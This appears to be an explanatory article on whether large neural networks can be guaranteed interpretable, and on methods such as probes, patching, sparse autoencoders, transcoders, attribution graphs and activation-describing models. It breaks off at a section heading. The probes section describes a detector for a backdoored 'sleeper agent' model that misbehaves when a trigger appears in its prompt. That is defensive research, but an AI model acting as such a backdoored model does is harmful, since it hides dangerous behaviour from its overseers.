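# Can the interpretability of large neural networks be guaranteed in principle?

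## What it would mean to guarantee that a network can be understood

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the shape of the network, a set of examples and a score for wrong answers. An automatic procedure, rather than an engineer, then adjusts the multipliers until the score is low. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are made this way.

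Interpretability research tries to work out what a large neural network does between input and output. One sceptical argument is roughly that training checks outputs, and many different internal computations give the same outputs, so nobody can guarantee that a network trained at large scale will represent the world the way people do, or in any form people could interpret. The premises are mostly true. How much follows from them depends on what "guarantee" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

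### Inside a trained network

The basic part is the neuron, or hidden unit. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers in the middle are the hidden layers, which, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, often show no pattern that a person can interpret. With a single hidden layer and a single output, the whole network is the formula

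f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + …

with one term per neuron, where w stands for the weights going in, b for the bias and a for the weight going out.

The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. The inference process is the whole computation the trained network performs to turn an input into an output ("inference" has a different meaning in statistics).

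Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. For a language model in its first stage of training, the right answer is the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a real text. Gradient descent calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The usual loss does not depend on whether a person could follow the hidden layers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that calls every orange thing a basketball would do very well on those photographs and on new ones from the same source.

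Large language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose parts Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in detail. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it:

stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The head compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It is a small network of the kind described above, with a hidden layer usually much wider than the stream. A "neuron" in a language model is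 one unit in that hidden layer. Every block only adds to the stream, so apart from some rescaling steps, the stream at any depth is the original input plus everything the blocks have contributed so far. Researchers can therefore ask what each block contributed, which is a large part of why they find transformers workable to study.

Researchers use a separate set of terms to describe what the numbers mean. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mix of many neurons. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of some concept, and that changing its strength change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things a person would consider unrelated. Features would be easier to identify if each concept had its own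 neuron, such as one that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This is geometrically possible because a space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. Researchers dispute whether superposition is the cause of polysemantic neurons in large models. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour, such as the pair of attention heads that a model uses to continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt.

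### Same answers, different insides

Two ReLU neurons can compute the same function with different activations. Suppose one has input weight 2 and output weight 1, the other has input weight 1 and output weight 2, and neither has a bias. Given the input 3, the first has an activation of 6 and the second has an activation of 3, but both output 6. Given −3, both output 0. Their outputs match for every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this property to explain why a factor can move between a neuron's input and output weights. No test of outputs can distinguish these two neurons, even though the first one's activation is twice as large for every positive input.

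Every ReLU neuron can be rescaled this way. The neurons in a layer can also be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as each keeps its own weights, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering works with any activation function, while rescaling fails for smooth ones such as the sigmoid or tanh.

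A researcher can divide out the scale and ignore the order, so these differences don't make a network harder to understand. Other changes that preserve the output are a bigger obstacle. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer networks without any ReLU, where the output is W₂W₁x. Inserting any invertible matrix Q after the first layer and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. The hidden activations, however, can look like almost anything. On a task about placing items in a hierarchy, the researchers picked out a perfectly accurate network whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted.

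That elephant was chosen deliberately, so it leaves open what ordinary training produces. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, tested this on one toy problem, XOR, in which each of two inputs is −1 or +1 and the right answer is "yes" when they differ. They trained 1,000 networks of two ReLU neurons each from random starting weights, and 296 reached a loss below one trillionth. The largest group, 88 networks, used the sum of the two inputs, and in cleaned-up form computes 1/√2 − |x₁ + x₂|/√2. The next largest, 83 networks, used the difference, and in cleaned-up form computes |x₂ − x₁|/√2 − 1/√2. In both cases a positive result means "yes".

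| Inputs | Difference network | Sum network | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | no |
| −1, +1 | +0.71 | +0.71 | yes |
| +1, −1 | +0.71 | +0.71 | yes |
| +1, +1 | −0.71 | −0.71 | no |
| 0, 0 (absent from training) | −0.71 | +0.71 | none |

One procedure measures how far apart the inputs are, and the other measures how nearly they cancel. They agree on everything in the training set but give opposite answers at the midpoint. The other 125 successful networks used variations on the same two ideas. So the random starting weights determined which procedure a network learned, even on about the simplest problem in the field.

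*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by conventional gradient descent to reproduce the skull. These networks take the position of a pixel and return its colour, so each hidden neuron's behaviour can be viewed as a picture. The evolved network was built out of fairly clean, reusable parts. In the other, several disconnected parts did the same job and unrelated jobs interfered with each other, which Kumar and colleagues liken to spaghetti code. They do not claim that gradient descent must always produce this, and a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model.

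In practice, training limits how freely a network's insides can vary, because many training recipes penalise large weights as well as fitting outputs. In the single-neuron example, weights of 2 and 1 have squares adding up to 5, while weights of √2 and √2 compute the same function with squares adding up to 4. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours the balanced version. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights among equivalent networks of this kind leaves only one possible pattern of similarities between the hidden representations. Braun and colleagues find that a network whose outputs must withstand random noise in its weights has much less freedom to contain arbitrary internal patterns such as the elephants. Neither result helps decide between the sum network and the difference network, since those compute different functions that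 happen to coincide on four points.

### Being like people and being readable by people

The sceptical claim has two parts: there is no guarantee that a network's representations resemble a person's, and no guarantee that a person could interpret them. Either part can be true without the other, though the two are easily confused.

People can understand a network even if it doesn't work the way they do. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network used Fourier structure (patterns built from sine and cosine waves) rather than memorised answers, a method few people use to add hours. The researchers could decode it because they recognised Fourier structure. A reader without the mathematics would presumably have seen only noise, so whether a network can be understood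 depends partly on who is reading it.

The human brain is the opposite case, since it is human-like but not transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent: a person can step through the whole model in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or people understand the learning algorithm well enough to know what it will converge to. The article adds that humans have none of these kinds of transparency. People do explain their decisions in words, but those explanations may come from a different process than the decisions did. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues against high hopes for understanding networks because people cannot explain their own choices in detail either. This argument does show that even a network that thought exactly as people do might be unreadable. It does not show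 that networks are as hard to study as brains, since a researcher can record every activation in a network, rerun it, and change any weight.

Similarity could still help with legibility, because people already have words for the concepts they share with a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one version of what it calls explanatory optimism as the hope that all neural systems arrive at the same concepts once they are large enough. If that were true, the vocabulary problem would shrink as networks grew. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may instead have machine-specific concepts, which are stable, reusable units of information that people have no natural way to describe. People can learn new concepts, so even this would not make a network permanently unreadable.

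### Four different guarantees

A guarantee that a network can be understood may be a promise that some explanation of it is small enough for a person to grasp. That limit is vague. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it might overwhelm any one developer. If a person must be able to step through every calculation, even a decision tree fails once it is big enough. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) judged that any precise explanation of a network with hundreds of billions of connections was "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand".

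The board game Go shows why this could be right even when the subject is simple. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, while playing at a strong human level takes a comparatively large neural network. The rules describe the game completely but explain almost nothing about why the network chose a particular move. A short description of the task therefore does not guarantee a short description of the inference process. The 2023 verdict depends largely on requiring the explanation to be "precise", and a rougher explanation might be both short and useful.

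An explanation may exist but be too hard to find, so a guarantee can also be that people, or their computers, can find it with a feasible amount of work. A network with only 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets of parts that could be the circuit for some behaviour. Nobody checks them one by one, and better methods may need far less work. But anyone who makes this guarantee has to say what the method is and why it would still be feasible on a bigger network. As of late 2026, according to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain how a network produces a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse.

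The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network actually computes, which a plausible explanation may not do. Suppose someone looks at one of the 88 sum networks and reports that it takes the difference of its inputs. This explanation predicts the output correctly on all four XOR inputs, but it is false. A guarantee of faithfulness would be a way to show that a given explanation is not wrong in this way. Researchers usually check an explanation by removing or altering the supposed mechanism, but they may find one part that causes the behaviour and overlook two others that also cause it.

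The remaining kind of guarantee is that people can train networks so that they come with a readable explanation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to the skull experiment, adds a pressure towards regular internal patterns while the network learns its task. This seems to change the representations a great deal and make the activations look more like those of the evolved networks. The result shows that a different training method can reduce the kind of disorder found in the conventional skull network, though more regular representations are not necessarily readable. This kind of guarantee would not cover models that companies have already trained in the ordinary way.

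### Not guaranteed is not impossible

The sceptical claim is that understanding is not guaranteed, which is much weaker than saying that it is impossible. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) accepts the sceptic's premise that nothing in gradient descent favours representations people can read. But nothing in natural selection favoured readable organisms either, and biologists have still learned a great deal about cells. Organisms have limited energy and space, networks have a limited number of weights, and such constraints produce recurring structures that researchers can find. The paper concludes that people can fully interpret neural networks, with an effort comparable to that of biology. This is a statement of belief, as is the opposite view that the models are too big. Barez and colleagues call the present limits "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", which is also a judgement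 about the future.

The worst case also differs from the usual one. A worst-case result is a theorem about the hardest network in some class, and training may never produce that network. The elephant is a network of this type. It proves that accuracy alone guarantees nothing about the hidden layer, but it is little evidence of what a researcher will find in a network trained by gradient descent. The XOR networks were trained by gradient descent and were odd in a milder way, with two tidy procedures where one might have expected one.

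Different kinds of evidence therefore address different parts of the question. Theorems can rule out a guarantee that covers every network, or establish one under stated assumptions, but they cannot show how often training produces networks that are hard to understand. *Automation Without Understanding* notes that no systematic mathematical theory yet describes how large networks form internal concepts, and a theorem about typical trained networks would probably need one. A proof about a particular network can establish how it behaves on every input in some range, but may not explain how the network produces that behavior. Researchers can check an explanation of a small network against every possible input, which is as close as anyone gets to certainty that the explanation is faithful. It is not yet known whether this carries over to networks billions of times larger.

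Measuring how similar networks are to people shows only indirectly whether the networks can be understood. These measurements also need care, since Theiss and colleagues show that rearranging a wide network can greatly change its similarity score without changing any output. Studies of large language models examine the systems people worry about. Researchers can refute an explanation by intervening on the model, but a success holds only for the behaviours and inputs they tried. A single good example of a network trained to be readable would prove that training can produce one. The remaining questions would be how much this training reduces performance and whether it still works at the size of the best models.

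## How researchers read a trained network

A researcher can record every activation in a network, but the recording is a very long list of numbers. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) divide the methods for interpreting it into those that only observe the network and those that change something inside it and measure the effect. Observation can show that a piece of information is present, but researchers have to intervene to show that the network uses it.

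### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the middle layers of a language model encode that a text is in French. She runs the model on a few thousand passages, saves the residual stream at one layer for each, and labels the passages "French" or "not French". She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

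score = w·h + b

is positive for French and negative otherwise. Here h is the saved activation, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The model itself doesn't change. Finally, she tests the probe on passages she held back.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to diagnostic thermometers in the hidden layers. If a probe scores well on new passages, the information is present and a weighted sum can extract it. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Researchers could give the probe hidden layers of its own, but a powerful probe may compute the answer from partial information or memorise it. One control is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on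 real labels. If a probe gets 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its high score probably reflects its own capacity more than what the network encodes.

Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network computes 3h₁ + 0h₂. If h₂ is 1 for French text and 0 for everything else, a probe can detect French every time, yet changing h₂ will never change the output. Weights in real models are rarely exactly zero, but Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

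Researchers can turn a probe into an intervention by deleting the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves h′ = (0, 4). The model then continues from h′ instead of h. If it performs worse at its task, either the deleted information mattered or something else removed with it did. If its performance doesn't change, the model may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere, so the result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use that information.

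Sometimes researchers only need to know whether a piece of information is present in a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. The detector uses a direction in the model's activations, calculated as the average activation on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, minus the average where it answers "no". None of those prompts contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the detector still separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. It can therefore warn of the bad behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model computes it.

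### Ablation and patching

To find out what a part of the network causes, researchers overwrite its activation and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Ablation overwrites the activation with zero or with its average value. Patching uses the value that the same part had on a different input. Either way, the measured effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

where M is a number read off the output, such as how far the score for the right word exceeds the score for a wrong one.

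The sum network that learned XOR is small enough to do this by hand. Written out with its two neurons, A and B, it is

output = 0.71 − 0.71·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.71·ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

where A is the neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). On the input (+1, +1), A has an activation of 2 and B has an activation of 0, so the output is −0.71, meaning "no". On (−1, +1), both are 0. Copying A's activation from that run into the (+1, +1) run moves the output to +0.71, so the answer flips to "yes". Copying B's activation changes nothing. It would be a mistake to conclude that B is useless, because on (−1, −1) it is B that produces the "no" and A that is idle.

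The result of patching depends on the replacement value as well as on the input. Replacing A's value of 2 with 0.5, its average over the four training inputs, gives an output of +0.35. The answer still flips, but the measured effect is a quarter smaller than when the replacement is zero.

The same tool can show that this network does not take the difference of its inputs. If it did, swapping hidden activations between the runs on (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) should not change the answer, because the difference is 0 for both. But swapping in A's activation flips the answer. Causal scrubbing applies this idea to larger networks. Researchers replace activations with ones from inputs that their hypothesis treats as equivalent, and check whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

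In a language model, a researcher might run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one attention head's activation from the Italian run into the French one, and measure how far the model's score for "Paris" falls relative to its score for "Rome". Path patching tests a single connection by replacing only what one part of the network sends to one other part, leaving the sender's other connections unchanged. Automatic circuit discovery repeats this over the whole network, starting at the output and working backwards. It deletes each connection whose effect is below a threshold, and the remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

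Testing connections one at a time requires a separate run for each, which is slow. Edge attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward runs and one backward run, using the slope of the output:

effect ≈ slope × (normal activation − replacement activation)

The slope formula is exact as long as the output responds in a straight line, but it can be wrong where a ReLU bends. The total entering neuron A, before the ReLU, is 2 on (+1, +1) and −2 on (−1, −1). Swapping one total for the other changes the output by 1.41. The formula predicts 2.83 because it doesn't account for the ReLU setting negative totals to zero.

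Researchers check a candidate circuit in two ways. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour persists when they overwrite everything outside it, and necessary if the behaviour breaks when they ablate the circuit. Barez and colleagues add that real circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once.

A more basic problem with patching is that researchers have to choose which parts to test beforehand. Learning that a certain MLP block matters explains little if that block does many unrelated things.

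### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find better parts without choosing the concepts in advance. It is a second network that takes in an activation from the original network and tries to reproduce it, with a hidden layer in between. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the hidden layer is often 32 or more times as wide as the activation. The equations are:

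- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, z is the list of feature strengths, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, so apart from its bias the decoder just adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

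The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² penalizes bad reconstructions, while λ sets the size of the penalty for using features. Without that second penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce activations by switching on thousands of features a little, and nobody could read the result. Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but gradient descent can't use that count because changing a feature's strength slightly, say from 2.0 to 1.9, leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero.

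In a simple example, the activation h has two numbers and the three invented features have the directions (1, 0) for "French", (0, 1) for "computer code" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "money". The encoder uses the same directions, and every bias is zero. For h = (−3, −4), the encoder computes −3 for French, −4 for code and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for money. ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros. The decoder multiplies the money direction by 5, which gives (−3, −4) again.

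| Activation h | French | Code | Money | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| (−1, −4) | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | (−2.28, −3.04) | 2.56 |

The bottom row is a French text about money, with a true strength of 2 for French and 5 for money. The two directions partly cancel, so the encoder fails to detect the French feature and underestimates the money feature. Three features fit into two dimensions here only because they seldom occur together. In general, the method assumes that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions and that few of them are active at once. Barez and colleagues treat the first assumption as a useful approximation, since researchers have found representations that don't fit it.

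The penalty favours understating the strength of every feature, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.1, a perfect reconstruction of (−3, −4) has no error and a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Lowering the money feature's strength from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.495, so the total falls to 0.4975. Training could also halve the penalty without making anything sparser, by doubling the length of the money direction and halving its strength. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

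Newer versions deal with shrinkage by changing the encoder. A JumpReLU encoder has a separate threshold for each feature and passes values above it through at full size. A top-k encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. k is usually between 32 and 150.

This process produces a list of feature strengths, such as "feature 3,829 has strength 5.0", but researchers still have to work out what each feature represents. They check the autoencoder by measuring its reconstruction error, and by replacing h with the reconstruction ĥ in the original model to see how much worse it predicts text. They should also retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, because the features often come out differently.

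### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network, not the computation that produced it. In a language model, much of that computation happens in the MLP blocks. In their 2024 work on transcoders, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that circuits are hard to trace through these blocks because a readable feature is typically a mixture of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

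A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole block. Its equations are almost the same as those of the autoencoder:

- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The target is different here. The input x is what goes into the MLP block, and ŷ has to match the block's true output y, so the loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the sparsity penalty. The result is a wider MLP block with few active units. Each unit has one list of weights for what switches it on and another for what it adds to the stream, so unlike an autoencoder feature, it supplies a small rule of the form "given this, write that".

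Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version that spans layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) z(1) + W(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

where z(1) is the list of features at layer 1 and W(1→ℓ) is the matrix that carries them to layer ℓ. The benefit is shorter explanations. Networks often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and separate transcoders would show this as a long chain of near-identical features. A cross-layer transcoder can merge the chain into one. Ameisen and colleagues point out the cost in faithfulness: if the original network really does build up the signal step by step, the transcoder hides that.

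Transcoders also require a lot of computing. A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 decoder matrices, and the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. For Gemma-2-9B, an open model of moderate size, Barez and colleagues put the computing time at about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip.

Each of these stand-ins is only as good as its match to the original network. Ladner and Althoff (2026) observe in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that people often base claims about what a model computes on a stand-in rather than on the model itself. They then compute formal bounds on the mismatch between the two.

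### Attribution graphs

Researchers can replace all of a network's MLP blocks at once with transcoders. The resulting replacement model keeps the original's attention heads but does the rest of its computation with sparse features. It matches the original rather poorly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest replacement model for an 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but without high confidence, and the two models agreed half the time. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

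So for each prompt they want to explain, researchers make a corrected version, which they call a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save everything.
2. They freeze the attention weights at their saved values, so each head still moves information between words but no longer chooses where to look. They also freeze the numbers by which the model rescales its stream.
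3. At every layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back in as a constant. If the block produced (3.0, 1.0) and the transcoder produced (2.6, 1.3), the error term is (0.4, −0.3).

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this is true by construction. Even a transcoder that produced only zeros would lead to an exact match, because the error terms would supply everything it failed to reproduce. The match is also only local. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point and drifts from it farther away.

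What the freezing buys is simple arithmetic. Between one feature and the next there is nothing left but multiplication and addition, so the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (fixed weight from s to t)

The fixed weight adds up every route by which s's output can reach t, through the stream and through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a target feature receives +2.0 from a feature for the word "Digital", −0.5 from another feature, and +0.7 from an error node. These add up to 2.2, the full value that goes into the target's threshold, but the 0.7 can't be traced further back because the error node has no inputs of its own. The size of the contributions from error nodes therefore roughly measures how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained.

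An attribution graph shows all of this, with the prompt's words at the bottom, features and errors in between, and candidate next tokens at the top. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, a program ignores the signs of the edge weights and rescales them so that the weights entering each node add up to one. It multiplies the weights along each path from a node to the output, so weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.2, and adds up the results to get the node's influence. It then removes the nodes with little influence, typically nine in ten, while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. A few hundred nodes may be left, which researchers group by hand.

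In one example, *Circuit Tracing* examines how a model completes the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The prompt gives the name followed by an open bracket and the letter N, and the model adds "DAG". The paper's graph of this computation has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the first letter of its word, and then into features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

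That is still a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement might reach the same answer another way. Researchers test it by changing features in the original. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for each word in turn, the related first-letter features weakened, as expected from the graph. They held the attention patterns fixed in these tests too, so the tests can't detect effects that work by changing those patterns. The whole method has this limitation, because the graph includes what an attention head carried from one word to another but not why the head attended to that word. The word "National" hardly figures in the acronym graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns.

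### Descriptions written by language models

Thirty million features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model label them. A program runs a large body of text through the network and records where each feature (or neuron) is most active. The language model then receives a sample of those passages and writes a short description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Hanna and colleagues recommend looking at weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, and at which next tokens the feature makes more or less likely.

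To score a description by simulation, researchers give another language model the description and some new text, but not the real activations. The model predicts how active the feature is on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four words are 0, 0, 8 and 1 and the predictions are 0, 1, 9 and 0, the correlation is 0.98. A description that is too vague or wrong gets a score near zero.

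Scoring by detection takes less computation but is coarser. The judge receives the description and a shuffled set of whole passages, and marks the ones it predicts will activate the feature. If five out of ten passages activate the feature and the judge picks four of those plus one wrong one, it has classified eight of the ten correctly. The judge gives only a yes or no for each passage, so detection can't distinguish a description that identifies the exact word from one that identifies only the topic.

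Both scores test a description against the feature's inputs and leave out its effects. Relying on either score therefore assumes that knowing when a feature is active is the same as knowing what it is. A feature might be active on every mention of Paris but contribute to the output only when the text is about fashion, and the description "mentions of Paris" would still score very well. The scores also depend on the judge's knowledge, because a correct description can score badly if the judge misunderstands it. Hanna and colleagues call the best way to evaluate descriptions an open question, and Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable.

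### Training a model to put activations into words

Another approach turns an activation directly into text, without a dictionary of features. Its simplest version, the logit lens, takes the stream at a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. This shows, in effect, what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, which they often don't. The tuned lens addresses this by adding a learned translation for each layer. Both methods give only a ranking of single tokens.

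Patchscopes uses the language model itself to describe its activations in whole phrases. The researcher writes a prompt that repeats each item, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with the one she wants to understand. If this works, the model continues the pattern by naming what the activation encodes. But the model wasn't trained with activations inserted from elsewhere, and its answers can be garbled.

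LatentQA fixes that by training a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations. Researchers first give the target model an instruction, for instance to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, and save an activation. They pair the activation with a question about how the assistant will behave and an answer that fits the instruction. They then fine-tune the copy on many such triples. Activation oracles extend this method with more varied training data. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a low-rank fine-tune of the model under study, which means that training adjusts the model through a small set of extra weights. Predictive concept decoders pass the activation through a short list of active concepts before answering, so a reader can see which concepts the answer is based on.

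These decoders must be trained on correct answers, which researchers have only when they arranged the input themselves. They then have to hope that the decoders also work on activations whose content nobody knows. Barez and colleagues raise the more awkward problem that a decoder may recover the original text from the activation and then guess a plausible answer from that text. If the text is a question about tax, "the model is thinking about tax" is a safe guess whatever the model is really doing.

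Natural language autoencoders get rid of the need for right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser takes in an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to reproduce the activation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the contrast, ordinary English takes the place that a learned dictionary has in a sparse autoencoder. The loss is

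loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(description of h)‖²

The copies can't start from scratch, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a stand-in task. They cut texts off at random points, save the activation at the last word, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text so far. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After that, the real training repeats these steps:

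1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each of them back into an activation.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with the closest reconstructions more likely in future.
4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce its own errors.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone give 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

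The loss doesn't reward a description for being true or for being in English, so in principle the two copies could end up using a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the starting summaries and a penalty for drifting from ordinary text to keep the descriptions readable. A false detail can also survive if it helps the reconstructor. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king who isn't in the text, presumably because the name helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation.

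Researchers can test a description by editing it. When a model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's stream. If the description had picked up on a real plan, the rhyme should change, and it did in about half of the attempts.

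A standard natural language autoencoder takes input from one layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that some information was easier to recover from earlier layers, so its verbaliser takes input from 28 layers at once, while its reconstructor still reconstructs only one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method to compare a model before and after light fine-tuning and describe what the fine-tuning changed.

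| Method | What it takes in | What it assumes | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations with labels for one property | The network encodes the property along a direction | Accuracy on new inputs, random-label controls, deleting the direction |
| Ablation and patching | One part's activation, plus a replacement value | The chosen parts are sensible units and the replacement is a fair comparison | Whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary, on new inputs too |
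| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | Activations are sums of a few feature directions | Reconstruction error, loss of performance, retraining from another random start, ablating features |
| Transcoder | The input and output of an MLP block | A wide block with few active units can imitate the original | Error in the imitated output, loss of performance |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, a set of transcoders and frozen attention | The replacement works the way the original does near this prompt | Share of influence from error terms, changing features in the original model |
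| Automated description | Passages that activate a neuron or feature | Knowing when it is active amounts to knowing what it is | Simulation and detection scores, review by people |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | An activation and a question | Skill learned on known answers carries over to unknown ones | Questions with known answers, comparison with a reader who sees only the text |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | A description good enough to rebuild the activation is informative about it | Variance explained, editing the description and steering the model |

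## Must a short and unique explanation exist?

The list of all the multiplications and additions that produced a neural network's output is a complete and exact explanation of that output, but it is far too long to help anyone. Interpretability researchers look for a shorter explanation on the assumption that one exists, which isn't guaranteed. They also tend to assume that two conflicting explanations of the same network can't both be correct, and this isn't guaranteed either.

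### Explanatory optimism

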